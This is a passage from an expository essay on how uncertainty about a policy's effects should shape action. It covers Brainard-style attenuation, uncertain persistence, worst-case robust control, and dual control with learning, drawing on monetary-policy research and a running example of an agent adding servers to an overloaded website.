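To compare the rules in an economy whose true effects they knew, they treated an estimated model as the truth and generated 10,000 artificial histories from it. They then estimated the effects afresh from each history and applied both rules. The median difference in loss between the rules was essentially zero, and the cautious rule had the lower loss 49.8% of the time. On average, however, the cautious rule's loss was lower by an amount equal to 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing. By their calculation, that is equivalent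 to avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 percentage points for five years.

The average differs from the median because the plug-in rule has a long tail of large losses. In the worst 1% of cases, its extra loss was several times the total loss from doing nothing. At every forecast date, it was also more likely to do worse than doing nothing, often about twice as likely.

The website example shows the same asymmetry. If the agent overestimates the multiplier as 3, its action is already slightly too small, and caution shrinks it further, raising the loss from 11 to 16. If it underestimates the multiplier as 1, caution cuts the loss from 100 to zero. The cautious rule has the lower loss only about 40% of the time here, yet its average loss is far lower. Someone who compared the two rules on a handful of ordinary cases could easily conclude that the plug-in rule was better.

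Kitagawa and Martinalli gave the policymaker more to decide. In their exercise a central bank at the start of 2006 chooses a path for the interest rate over eight quarters. It can surprise the public every quarter, or it can announce its plans in advance, in which case it controls the expected rate at three dates. They compared the plug-in rule with a Bayes rule, which minimizes the expected loss given the data and some prior beliefs about the economy. (The cautious rule is the Bayes rule for an agent with no prior beliefs.)

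The Bayes rule and the plug-in rule were tested in 5,000 versions of the economy that were plausible given the data, with up to 400 simulated sets of estimates for each version. The Bayes rule had a lower average loss than the plug-in rule in 95.1% of the versions when the bank announced its plans, and in more than 99.9% when it relied on surprises. The plug-in rule's median regret was 3 times that of the Bayes rule with announced plans and 8 times with surprises.

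These percentages differ from the near-draw in the other simulation partly because they count different things. Montiel Olea and colleagues counted single histories, in which luck often favours the plug-in rule. Kitagawa and Martinalli averaged over hundreds of sets of estimates for each version of the economy before picking a winner, so the rare disasters affected every comparison. The plug-in rule also acts on a larger number of imprecise estimates when it sets a path of rates than when it sets a single change.

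The test helped the Bayes rule by drawing the versions of the economy from beliefs similar to those the rule starts with. But Kitagawa and Martinalli also discarded estimates that led either rule to an extreme path, about 1% of estimates in the surprise setting, and the plug-in rule had the larger loss in nearly all of those. In a few of the discarded cases, the Bayes rule produced the extreme path because one of the values it averaged over implied that the bank had almost no effect on its own interest rate. Keeping them would have reversed the ranking in 31 of the 5,000 versions.

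In their historical exercise, the Federal Reserve's rate was close to 4% at the end of 2005. In the surprise setting, the plug-in rule raised it to 15.2% in the second quarter, lowered it for three quarters, and had it at 16.2% by the seventh. Policy under the Bayes rule was also much tighter than the Federal Reserve's, but it followed a smoother and more moderate path. In the announcement setting, the two rules differed in direction. The plug-in rule soon took the rate below 3%, while the Bayes rule kept it above the Federal Reserve's actual path. Given the uncertainty, the expected loss was 69 for the Bayes announcement, 150 for the actual path and 180 for the plug-in announcement.

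With several instruments, the correction adjusts each action by a different amount. It cuts most where the effects are least certain, and it can change the sign of an action. Pulling the plan back toward the status quo by a simpler formula gives little of the benefit. Kitagawa and Martinalli tested one such formula, a James–Stein rule, which is an established statistical method for shrinking several estimates at once. In the surprise setting, the plug-in rule's median regret was 8 times that of the Bayes rule but only 1.3 times that of the James–Stein rule.

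### Earlier estimates, and why the sizes differ

Economists had been measuring the correction for decades before these papers, with very different results. In the late 1990s, Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin found that uncertainty about the multiplier should reduce the response of US interest rates by only about 2.5%. In 2000, Brian Sack found an effect large enough to explain much of why the Federal Reserve changes interest rates gradually. Glenn Rudebusch found a negligible effect in a 2001 paper on whether the Federal Reserve was too timid. For Britain, Hall, Salmon and colleagues used a five-equation model and a rule that set the supply of central bank money in *Uncertainty and simple monetary policy rules* (1999). They confirmed the direction of Brainard's result for both additive and multiplicative uncertainty.

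Williams also cites an estimate of about 10% by Andrew Levin and colleagues. The table lists each numerical estimate with the signal-to-noise ratio that would produce the same reduction under the basic formula.

| Estimate | Instrument | Reduction in the response | Equivalent t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrella and Mishkin | interest rate | 2.5% | 6.2 |
| Levin and colleagues | interest rate | 10% | 3 |
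| Williams | interest rate | 17% | 2.2 |
| Montiel Olea and colleagues | one-off change in the interest rate | 29% | 1.5 |
| Williams | bond purchases | 50% | 1 |

Some of the spread reflects real differences in knowledge, since bond purchases were much less familiar than interest rates. But the four estimates for interest rates still range from 2.5% to 29%, even though they all concern the same country and nearly the same instrument.

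Much of that variation comes from how many coefficients each model treats as uncertain. Sack used a vector autoregression. Martin and Salmon (1999), in *Should Uncertain Monetary Policy-Makers Do Less?*, applied the same method to Britain. They calculated the best interest rate rule as if every coefficient were exact, then again with each coefficient as uncertain as its standard error implied. A model of this kind with four variables and four past values of each has 64 such coefficients, and the data are enough to estimate only a few of them well. A small model with two or three equations assumes most of those coefficients are zero and estimates the rest more precisely. This justifies a smaller correction if the assumptions are right, but if they are wrong, the model has reduced variance by adding bias, and the small correction understates the real uncertainty.

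The choice of estimator matters for the same reason. The 29% reduction is based on local projections, which give noisier estimates than the vector autoregression in the study that Montiel Olea and colleagues followed. The figure also reflects the noise at every horizon up to five years.

The best reduction also depends on how long output gaps last. In Williams's basic model, one year's output gap (the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain) does not directly affect the next year's. When Williams let half of each year's gap carry over, the best reduction for bond purchases fell from 50% to 28%. A plausible reason is that any gap the central bank leaves open then does damage for longer. In models like Rudebusch's, where gaps persist and the central bank can respond again every quarter, the best attenuation can therefore be smaller than the one-shot formula suggests.

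Finally, the standard errors are probably too small. Williams points out that they don't reflect how researchers choose their sample and equations before the final estimate, or the tendency of journals to publish clear results. In Bayesian estimates, some of the apparent precision may also come from prior beliefs that have little evidence behind them. If a published t of 3 comes from a standard error that should have been 50% larger, the correct t is 2, and the right reduction doubles from 10% to 20%.

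## When uncertainty calls for stronger action

All the estimates above concern the strength of the instrument and support doing less. But an agent can know exactly how much of the gap a server will close and still be unsure what will happen to the rest. The website's overload may clear by itself within the hour, or it may grow because users whose requests fail tend to send them again. Economists call the share of a gap that carries over from one period to the next its *persistence*. When persistence is uncertain, the best action is often larger than it would be if persistence were known.

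Around 2000, several economists arrived at forceful policies in another way, by assuming a policymaker who could not put probabilities on a model's possible errors and so prepared for the worst of them. Preparing for the worst does not always make policy more aggressive, though some readers concluded that it does.

### Uncertain persistence

Suppose the agent knows that each server reduces the gap by 2 points, so it has no reason to attenuate. The gap is again 10. Adding *a* servers at short notice is expensive and costs 4*a*², in the same units as the agent's loss. In the second hour servers are free, but the agent must order them before it learns how much of the remaining overload has persisted.

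If persistence is known, the agent can remove whatever remains in the second hour at no cost. It only has to weigh the squared gap in the first hour against the price of the servers:

(10 − 2a)² + 4a²

This total is lowest at 2.5 servers, where it is 50. Five points of overload then remain for an hour, and the gap and the servers each contribute 25.

Now suppose that the remaining overload either disappears in the second hour or doubles, with equal probability. Persistence is 0 or 2, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 1. With 5 points left over, the agent expects 5 points in the second hour and orders 2.5 free servers to remove them. The actual overload is either zero or 10, and the load ends up 5 points too low or 5 points too high. Free servers can remove the average overload but not the spread around it. The spread adds a term equal to the variance of persistence, here 1, times the square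 of the gap left open:

(10 − 2a)² + 1 × (10 − 2a)² + 4a²

The best first action rises to 3.33 servers. Staying at 2.5 would give an expected loss of 75, compared with 66.7.

The new term resembles the s²a² in the attenuation formula, but it grows with the gap the agent leaves instead of the action it takes. A larger action therefore makes the outcome more predictable. For a variance v, the best first action is 5(1 + v)/(2 + v), which is 4 servers when v is 3. It approaches 5 as v increases but never exceeds it, because a fully closed gap cannot grow. If servers were free in the first hour too, the agent would add all 5 at once, regardless of its uncertainty about persistence.

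Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, derived this result for a government that uses its spending to steer national income. Earlier writers had attributed stronger responses to correlations of the kind Brainard described, and Shupp showed that uncertain persistence is a separate cause. The result holds only if acting carries a penalty, as in the website example, because otherwise the government would close the whole gap anyway. Shupp also simulated a model with two instruments over twelve periods. Under certainty, the best opening setting of one instrument was 31.8. Uncertainty about how the economy carries over from one period to the next raised it to about 35, and uncertainty about the strength of both instruments lowered it to 26.9. With every kind of uncertainty at once it was 29.5, so uncertainty about strength had the larger effect,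 though only for the variances Shupp chose.

### Craine, Söderström and a question of measurement

Economists usually trace the result to Craine's *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty* (1979). *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) describes the model, in which output depends on its previous value and on money supply growth, and the central bank targets only output. If the bank is unsure how much of output carries over from one period to the next, it should act more aggressively, which in this model means slower money growth on average than under certainty.

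*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) reached a similar conclusion about interest rates. In its model, inflation depends on past inflation and past output, and output responds to the interest rate after a delay. When the persistence of inflation is uncertain, the central bank may do best to respond more strongly to shocks, because this makes future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about the other parameters weakens the response, as Brainard would predict.

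Söderström's result holds only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation. Concern for output has the same effect as the 4a² term in the website example, since it makes the bank leave some inflation in place for a while. A bank that cares only about inflation already aims to return it to target as fast as it can, so uncertain persistence gives it no reason to act more strongly. Yet Craine's bank also had only one target, and its best policy did change.

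Pinkwart traced the disagreement to the way the two models measure their variables. Söderström measured inflation as a deviation from the bank's target and assumed that the persistence of this deviation was independent of other shocks. When inflation is exactly on target, the deviation is zero, so uncertain persistence adds no uncertainty about future inflation. If persistence applies to the whole inflation rate instead, future inflation is uncertain even when current inflation is exactly 2%, and lower inflation is easier to predict. The bank should then keep its interest rate slightly higher than under certainty, even when inflation is on target and output is normal.

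The same distinction matters for the website. Suppose servers are free, the target load is 60%, the current load is 70%, and the share of the load that carries over into the next hour has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If this uncertainty applies only to the 10 points of excess load, the agent should add 5 servers. If it applies to the whole load, the agent should add 5.3 and bring the load about 0.6 points below target, because a smaller load fluctuates less. The extra 0.3 is a fixed amount, like the adjustment for correlation between the multiplier and shocks, and the agent should add it even when the load is already on target.

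Pinkwart does not think either assumption is right in general. The difference between them matters most when the target changes. In 2010 Olivier Blanchard and colleagues proposed raising inflation targets from 2% to 4%. Pinkwart calculated that, with the higher target, uncertainty about persistence would justify a higher normal interest rate than certainty would. Lowering the target would have the opposite effect.

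### Preparing for the worst case

The analysis so far assumes that the policymaker knows the probability of each possible multiplier or persistence, which is often unrealistic. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* concludes that the most credible methods often give only a range for the coefficients that matter most in monetary policy, and that policymakers need ways to make decisions when they have only a range. One way is *robust control*, which economists borrowed from engineering. The policymaker starts with one model, considers a set of others close to it, and applies the worst-case criterion to the whole set.

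In a comment on Laurence Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies*, Thomas Sargent (1999) treated Ball's model of a small open economy as a good approximation whose errors would look like shocks. Ball had assumed that the shocks in one period were unrelated to those in the next. Sargent let them follow any pattern over time, as long as their overall variance stayed the same, and looked for an interest rate rule that would hold up under the most damaging pattern. In that pattern, the shocks were larger than Ball's and lasted longer. The best defence was to respond to every shock as if it would last, which made the rule respond more strongly. Sargent concluded that caution here "does not translate into 'doing less.'"

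Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, used a two-equation model of the US economy and tried several definitions of the possible errors. The table shows how strongly the interest rate responds in both studies. Ball's model uses long-run inflation as its measure.

| Model and assumption | Response to inflation | Response to output |
|---|---|---|
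| Ball's model, taken as exact | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Ball's model, strongest concern about errors | 2.08 | 1.55 |
| US model, taken as exact | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| US model, worst case over shocks and model errors together | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| US model, worst case over model errors that change with time | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Onatski and Stock attribute the strong responses to the worst case for a central bank, an economy that is unstable when left alone and barely reacts to interest rates. Only a very forceful rule could control it. But if the economy is close to the original model, the same rule makes it more volatile than necessary. Sargent's figures also show this drawback. The measure of the worst-case miss fell from 3.13 to 2.22, but the ordinary miss, assuming Ball's model was right, rose from 1.57 to 1.97.

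The size of the effect depends heavily on which errors the policymaker considers. The response of 6.42 comes from a calculation that combines model errors with bad shocks, and Onatski and Stock object that the worst case can then consist of bad shocks alone. They prefer to consider only model errors and let them change over time, which raises the response to inflation by about a fifth. When they assumed fixed errors instead, the rules that could withstand the largest errors responded to inflation less than the ordinary rule did.

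*Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni, 2002) also found that uncertainty led to stronger responses. In its model, households and firms look ahead, and the policymaker knows only a range for the parameters. The method treats policy as a game in which an opponent picks the worst parameters after the policymaker picks a rule. A follow-up, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, added uncertainty about the shocks and found that the robust rule was likely to react more to both inflation and output.

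Tetlow and von zur Muehlen estimated a forward-looking model of the US economy and found that guarding against one-time shifts in its parameters called for a more aggressive policy rule, while guarding against errors in its dynamics called for a less aggressive one, close to the rule they had estimated from actual policy. *Monetary policy rules*, a policy brief on a large set of models, also recommends more restrained responses to inflation and finds that uncertainty about the model calls for additional caution.

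### Barlevy's reply

Barlevy argued that the aggressive results came from the models, not from the worst-case criterion. The simplest check was to apply the criterion to Brainard's own problem, with one target and an uncertain multiplier. In this version, the policymaker knows only the lowest and highest values the multiplier could take.

For any action, the largest loss occurs at one end of the multiplier's range. At the low end, too much of the gap remains, and at the high end, the action overshoots. The policymaker can reduce the larger loss by adjusting the action until the two losses are equal. If the whole range is positive, this happens when the action equals the gap divided by the midpoint of the range.

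If the multiplier lies between 1 and 3, an agent minimizing its worst-case loss should add the full 5 servers, as it would if it were certain the multiplier was 2, the midpoint. It will miss by 5 points at either end of the range, for a loss of 25. With 4 servers it would miss by 6 points at the low end, for a loss of 36. Adding 4 servers minimized the average loss when 1 and 3 were equally likely, so minimizing the worst-case loss calls for stronger action here than minimizing the average.

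Attenuation returns if the range extends further above the best estimate than below it. Suppose the agent's best estimate is 2 but the multiplier could be anywhere from 1 to 5. The midpoint is 3, and the best action falls to 3.33 servers. If the range instead runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the midpoint is 1.5 and the best action rises to 6.67. Barlevy argues that the right response depends on whether the instrument is more likely to be much stronger or much weaker than the policymaker expects.

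If the range includes negative values, so that servers might add to the load, doing nothing has the smallest worst-case loss, because it keeps the loss at 100 while any action could widen the gap. Montiel Olea and colleagues found the same result for several targets.

The best action drops suddenly to zero when the bottom of the range becomes negative. If the top stays at 3 and the bottom falls from 1 towards zero, the best action rises from 5 servers to nearly 6.67, because the agent guards against weaker servers. With the bottom at 0.01, it adds 6.64 servers and its largest possible loss is 98.7. With the bottom at −0.01, the same 6.64 servers could produce a loss of 101.3, so the agent adds none and accepts a loss of 100. This improves the worst case by 1.3, but if the true multiplier is 2, it raises the loss from about 11 to 100.

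Barlevy says that the criterion has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in such cases. The ends of the range are also usually a matter of judgment. In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, Barlevy compares an economist with a hiker who is lost one mile from a straight road and has forgotten its direction. The hiker knows exactly which positions of the road are possible, but an economist has to decide which models to admit, and rules some out while keeping others that are hard to distinguish from them with the data. For the website, somebody has to decide whether −0.01 is possible, and the action depends entirely on that decision.

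Lars Svensson objected that robust control can let very unlikely models determine policy. Barlevy replies that a policymaker who can't assign probabilities has no grounds for calling any model unlikely, and that the choice of criterion is a matter of taste. This is a fair defence when there is no evidence about which models are likely. But an agent that has measured its servers even once knows more than a range of possible values, and its criterion should use that measurement.

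### Persistence under both criteria

Barlevy then examined the feature that made Sargent's rule aggressive. A shock carries over from one period to the next, and the policymaker knows exactly how strong the instrument is but not how much of the shock will persist. The policymaker must choose a fixed fraction of the last shock to offset in advance. Suppose persistence is either 0.3 or 0.9. A policymaker who was sure it was 0.6, the midpoint, would offset 60% of the last shock.

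At 60%, the error is 0.3 in either direction, but offsetting too little does more damage than offsetting too much. Too little is offset when persistence is 0.9, and shocks then accumulate to a variance nearly five times as large as when persistence is 0.3. The worst-case criterion therefore raises the fraction to 71%. Minimizing the average loss, with the two persistence values equally likely, raises it to 80%.

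In this example, the worst-case policymaker responds less aggressively than the other. Barlevy showed more generally that both criteria lead to a response above the midpoint when shocks tend to persist, which is strong evidence that the persistence causes the aggressive response.

Giannoni's result has a different source, which Barlevy illustrates with a bank that cares about both inflation and output. Suppose a shock would raise inflation 10 points above target, and the bank can lower inflation only by reducing output. Its loss is the sum of the two squared misses. If each point of output lowers inflation by 1 point, the bank should cut output by 5 points and let inflation run 5 points above target. If each point of output might lower inflation by only half a point, the worst-case plan cuts output by 4 points and lets inflation run 8 points above target. The bank now protects output more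 aggressively and fights inflation less aggressively, so calling the policy "aggressive" without naming the target would be misleading.

Uncertain inflation persistence became a practical problem after the pandemic. The IMF working paper *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) applied the worst-case approach to the European Central Bank in early 2023. Inflation had passed 10% a few months earlier, and nothing in the euro's history showed how long it would last. In the paper's baseline forecast, the bank's interest rate peaked at 3.7%. Guarding against high persistence would have raised that peak by up to 0.6 percentage points.

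They also simulated a bank that assumed low persistence and waited to find out. If persistence turned out to be high, this bank had to raise rates much more sharply later, and its losses were larger than under the robust policy. Overestimating persistence led to comparatively small losses. These results come from a model that considers only uncertainty about persistence. The working paper mentions uncertainty about how strongly interest rates work but does not build it into the recommendation. By Brainard's argument, that uncertainty would have favored smaller rate changes.

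### Is acting or waiting riskier?

An agent can often tell whether uncertainty calls for more or less action, before calculating anything, by asking whether acting or waiting exposes the outcome to more of that uncertainty. When the agent doesn't know how much load a new server will handle, each one it adds widens the range of possible results, which is a reason to add fewer. But if the remaining overload may double within the hour, leaving more of it also widens the range, and the agent has a reason to clear more now. Uncertainty about traffic that will arrive whatever the agent does is not a reason to add more servers or fewer.

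When acting and waiting are both risky, the agent has to compare the sizes of the two risks. In the two-hour example, suppose the multiplier again has a standard deviation of 1. The agent can work out the true multiplier from what happens in the first hour, so only the first action has an uncertain strength. The table gives the best number of servers for that action.

| | Persistence known | Persistence with variance 1 |
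|---|---|---|
| Multiplier known to be 2 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Multiplier with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 | 2.22 | 2.86 |

With both kinds of uncertainty, the agent should add 2.86 servers, more than the 2.5 it would add if it were certain of everything. The two effects cancel when the variance of persistence is one-third. Above that, the agent should add more than 2.5 because waiting is the greater risk. However uncertain persistence becomes, the best first action stays below 4 servers, the number Brainard's formula gives when servers cost nothing.

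## Learning from one's own actions

In the two-hour example, the agent could work out the true multiplier from the first hour's results, which is possible only if the multiplier stays the same. A *fixed* multiplier is one unknown number that applies to every action. A *redrawn* multiplier takes a new value from the same distribution each time the agent acts. The distinction matters a great deal when the agent acts repeatedly, but not for a single action, where the best number of servers is 4 in both cases.

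### Fixed and redrawn multipliers

Suppose the multiplier is fixed at 1 or 3, the load monitor is exact, and the gap of 10 lasts until the agent closes it. The agent adds 4 servers. If the load falls by 4 points, the multiplier is 1 and the agent adds 6 more. If the load falls by 12, the multiplier is 3 and the agent removes two-thirds of a server. Both cases end with the load on target after two steps, so caution delays the agent by at most one step. Adding a tenth of a server would have revealed the multiplier just as well, so the agent has no reason to act more strongly to learn.

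Now suppose each new batch of servers runs on whatever machines the supplier has free, so every batch has its own multiplier. The agent can't learn about the next batch from earlier ones, so the expected losses already worked out for a single action apply at every step. Each certainty-equivalent action multiplies the expected squared gap by 1/t², and each attenuated action multiplies it by 1/(1 + t²). The table starts from a gap of 10, or 100 when squared.

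| t | Factor per step, attenuated | Factor per step, certainty-equivalent | After five steps, attenuated | After five steps, certainty-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 33 | 102,400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

At t = 0.5 the multiplier could be −2 or 6. The certainty-equivalent agent adds 5 servers, and the load either rises by 10 points or falls by 30. The gap doubles in both cases, and it doubles again at every later step. The attenuating agent adds 1 server, which leaves a gap of 12 or 4 points. With a fixed multiplier and exact readings, ignoring the uncertainty would double the gap only once.

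In Martin's model of monetary policy, multipliers are redrawn each period, and the best share of the gap to close is the same however many periods remain. When a gap lasts until policy removes it, Martin finds that attenuation spreads the response out without reducing its total. If every batch happened to have the average strength, the website agent would add 4 servers, then 0.8, then 0.16, and so on, for a total of 5. If half of any remaining gap faded each hour, the total would be 4.4, and if the remaining gap doubled each hour, it would be 6.7. Martin attributes the uncertainty partly to estimation error, but a central bank that has poorly estimated a fixed multiplier should learn from its own decisions, and the model does not include such learning.

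When the multiplier is redrawn at every step, there is also a limit to how unstable a system an agent can control. If whatever remains of the gap grows by a factor f between steps, the expected squared gap shrinks only when f² is less than 1 + t². For the website, the agent can cope with an overload that slightly more than doubles each hour. At t = 0.5 the limit is growth of 12% an hour, and no rule can do better. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) derives such limits for any distribution of the multiplier and for several definitions of stability. The definition matters because an agent can be certain to hit the target eventually even while its expected squared gap grows. For example, an agent that always assumes the website's multiplier is 1 would close the gap completely half the time and otherwise turn it into a gap twice as large on the other side. It would eventually hit the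 target, but its expected squared gap would double at every step.

### Noisy readings

When the multiplier is fixed and readings are noisy, an agent learns more about the multiplier from larger actions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the agent can estimate the multiplier with an error of 3 by adding one server, or 0.75 by adding four. Adding only one server at a time, it would need sixteen separate readings to reach the same precision as a single reading with four.

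A small example shows how much this should strengthen the action. The agent rents servers by the hour, and without them the load would be 10 points too high every hour. The multiplier is fixed at either 1 or 3. Traffic shifts each reading by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 points. If the agent rents *a* servers, the two possible multipliers produce results 2*a* points apart, while traffic spreads the readings over 20 points. Each reading therefore has an *a*/10 chance of ruling out one multiplier, or 40% with four servers. Otherwise the reading fits both equally well and the agent learns nothing.

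Excluding the loss from traffic itself, the expected loss this hour is 20 + 5(a − 4)². With one more hour to come, that hour's expected loss is zero if the agent has learned the multiplier and 20 if it hasn't. Each extra server raises the chance of learning by 10 percentage points, which lowers the next hour's expected loss by 2. The best first action is therefore 4.2 servers, or 4.32 with two more hours to come.

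If the agent expects to go on for a very long time, it should minimize its total loss up to the moment it learns. That total is the expected loss per hour divided by the chance of learning per hour, and it is smallest at

a = g / √(b² + s²)

which is 4.47 servers. This is always less than the certainty-equivalent action, g/b. As a share of that action, it is the square root of the share in the attenuation formula. The table compares this agent with one that learns from its readings but always takes the one-shot action.

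| t | One-shot share | Share when learning has lasting value | Reduction in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 89% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 83% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 38% |

Experimenting is much more useful when the agent is very unsure of the multiplier than when it already has a fair idea of it. In *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, Prescott (1972) studied a more general problem, in which a policymaker acts over many periods and the outcome depends on the instrument through an unknown slope, as in a simple regression. Experimenting to learn the slope conflicts with stabilizing the outcome, but here too it becomes important when uncertainty about the slope is large.

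The need to learn can sometimes push the best action above the certainty-equivalent one. Suppose the gap is only 1 point this hour but will be 10 in the next. The certainty-equivalent action is now 0.5 servers and the one-shot attenuated action is 0.4, but the best action is 0.6. Overshooting a small gap does little harm, and the knowledge will be useful when the gap is large. Volker Wieland's *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* finds this pattern in a model where a central bank is unsure of the natural rate. The best policy in the model is usually less aggressive than one that ignores uncertainty. The exceptions occur when uncertainty is very high and inflation is close to target.

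### Beliefs that confirm themselves

So far, the website agent has known how high the load would be without its servers. If it has to estimate both this load and the multiplier, it may never learn either.

Suppose that adding *a* servers costs 4*a*², as in the two-hour example. The true gap is 10 and the true multiplier is 2, so the best action is to add 2.5 servers. But the agent believes that the gap is 8.33 and the multiplier is 1. Given those beliefs, it should add 1.67 servers, and it predicts that 6.67 points of overload will remain. The true remainder is also 10 − 2 × 1.67 = 6.67. Because the prediction is right on average, the agent can't learn from the data that it should add 50% more servers.

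An agent could separate the multiplier from the gap by varying its actions, but one that acts on its current beliefs tends to stop varying them. As its beliefs settle, so do its actions, and readings taken at nearly the same number of servers can't tell the two apart. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, proved a general version of this for a decision-maker that has a correct model, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and can go on forever. Its probability of learning the truth is zero if its action changes smoothly with its beliefs and responds to changes in the estimated slope that the current data can't check. The website agent meets these conditions whenever servers have a cost. Decision-makers with identical goals and starting beliefs can end up overconfident or underconfident, depending only on the outcomes they happened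 to see.

The theorem doesn't cover a rule that chooses actions so that the predicted outcome exactly equals a target, and Kaji and colleagues note that complete learning can be likely under such a rule. If servers were free, the website agent would come to follow such a rule as its uncertainty shrank. A wrong belief that matched the data would then be harmless, because the agent would always predict a load on target, and the data could match that prediction only if the load was on target.

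Wieland (1999), in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, simulated how such errors could harm policy at a central bank that controls money growth and has to learn both parameters of a linear relation while using it to set policy. The simulations reproduced the uncertainty that followed German reunification in 1990, when old estimates of how policy worked might no longer hold. A bank that updated its estimates but ignored how its own actions affected future estimates could let money growth and inflation stay too high for a long time, as happened in Germany. The optimal policy stabilized the economy significantly better and made this bias less likely. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* adds that under this policy, the bank experiments with tighter money as soon as inflation rises.

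### Controllers that stop learning

Engineers call this subject *dual control*, because every action both moves the system and reveals how it works. A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term in 1960. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) describes the conflict between controlling and learning as a paradox, since good control calls for small signals and good estimation for large ones.

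Engineers also use the attenuation formula, in a design called a cautious controller. This controller has a known weakness when the multiplier drifts over time. High uncertainty leads to a small action, which reveals little about the multiplier, while the drift adds new uncertainty, so the next action is smaller still. Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*, and Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) is an early report on it.

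Suppose the website's multiplier drifts each hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the readings have an error of 3 points. After some unlucky readings, the agent's estimate is 0.2 with a variance of 1.5. The agent again rents by the hour and faces a gap of 10 each hour. If the estimate stays at 0.2, the agent rents 1.3 servers, then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Its uncertainty rises each hour because the drift adds more uncertainty than the readings remove. The true multiplier may meanwhile have returned to 2, but the agent is renting too few servers to notice quickly. The agent would look timid to an operator, although it is applying the one-shot formula correctly at every step.

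Ritschel considers cautious controllers useful when the parameters are constant or nearly so, and unsuitable for systems that change over time. The fixes in the lecture include setting a minimum size for the action, limiting how uncertain the estimate may become, and adding small test signals. Another is to include the quality of the estimates in the loss, which *Adaptive dual control* (2002) also recommends. One version of this gives a formula that covers all the rules so far:

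a = bg / (b² − ρs²)

The formula reduces to the attenuation formula when ρ = −1 and gives the certainty-equivalent action when ρ = 0. Positive values of ρ make the agent act more strongly in order to learn. For the website, ρ = 0.5 gives 5.7 servers. The size of the action needs a limit because the denominator reaches zero when ρ equals t². Without one, an agent whose tools have very uncertain effects could take an enormous action to learn about them.

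These fixes are approximations. An optimal dual controller has to consider every belief it might hold after every possible reading, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) calls the general problem intractable. The paper proposes a bonus for exploring where uncertainty is high, which keeps the calculation simple.

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, used the worst-case criterion to derive an explicit solution for problems where the system may be unstable when left alone and the controller may not know whether its action pushes the system up or down. For a single decision, that doubt made doing nothing the best worst-case choice. In an unstable system, doing nothing lets the gap grow, so the controller eventually has to find out which way its action works. Rantzer's controller adds a random element to its action when it has too little data, then acts on its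 estimates as if they were exact once it has enough. In one simulation, it did nothing for three steps because exploring wasn't yet worthwhile, then took one random action and quickly learned the parameters.

### Plans and step-by-step decisions

An operator might ask the agent to announce its actions for the next two hours. If the agent knows its multiplier and announces its best plan, it will on average do what it announced, though surprises may make it change the second action. Building on Theil's 1957 theorem, Kitagawa and Martinalli proved this for a central bank that sets its interest rate by surprise each period.

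They then showed that the result generally fails when the bank is still learning. In the website example with hourly rental and noisy readings, the best fixed plan is to rent 4 servers each hour. An agent that recalculates after the first hour has a 40% chance of knowing the multiplier by then. If it does, it will rent either 10 or 3⅓ servers, which average 6⅔. Otherwise it will rent 4 again. On average, it will therefore rent 5.07 servers in the second hour, more than the 4 in the fixed plan.

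Each action equals the average multiplier times the gap, divided by the average squared multiplier. The plan uses today's averages. The recalculating agent computes a new ratio after each reading, and the average of these ratios generally differs from the plan's ratio. A third agent also considers what its first action will teach it.

| Agent | First hour | Second hour, on average | Expected loss over both hours |
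|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes its plan in advance | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Recalculates after the first reading | 4 | 5.07 | 32 |
| Also plans to learn | 4.2 | 5.12 | 31.8 |

Kitagawa and Martinalli proved that the third kind of policymaker generally takes a different first action from the other two, but did not measure how different. Here, nearly all the benefit comes from using the reading, and very little from acting more strongly to improve it. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Svensson and Williams similarly found in 2008, in a more general model, that learning could bring substantial benefits while experimentation brought modest or even insignificant ones. Experimentation usually made policy slightly more aggressive, but in one case made it less aggressive.

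Acting can also correct the bias in logs left by operators who added servers whenever traffic surged. An agent that chooses the number of servers without reacting to the surge breaks the link between servers and traffic. Kitagawa and Martinalli show that a policy which departs from the old pattern can identify an effect that cannot be identified from the historical data. But the agent must not treat its own decision to add servers as evidence of a surge, as it would an operator's decision, or it will draw the wrong conclusion about the multiplier.

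### When experimenting is unwise

All these examples assume that a bad result causes one hour's loss and doesn't affect later hours. If an overloaded database might lose customers' data, the agent can't use what it learns to undo the harm. It should experiment on a copy of the system, or take actions small enough to be safe and accept that it will learn slowly. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) similarly lets a controller explore only within safety and budget limits. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) warns that experiments may be particularly harmful when the economy is non-linear, because the damage may then grow faster than the size of the action.

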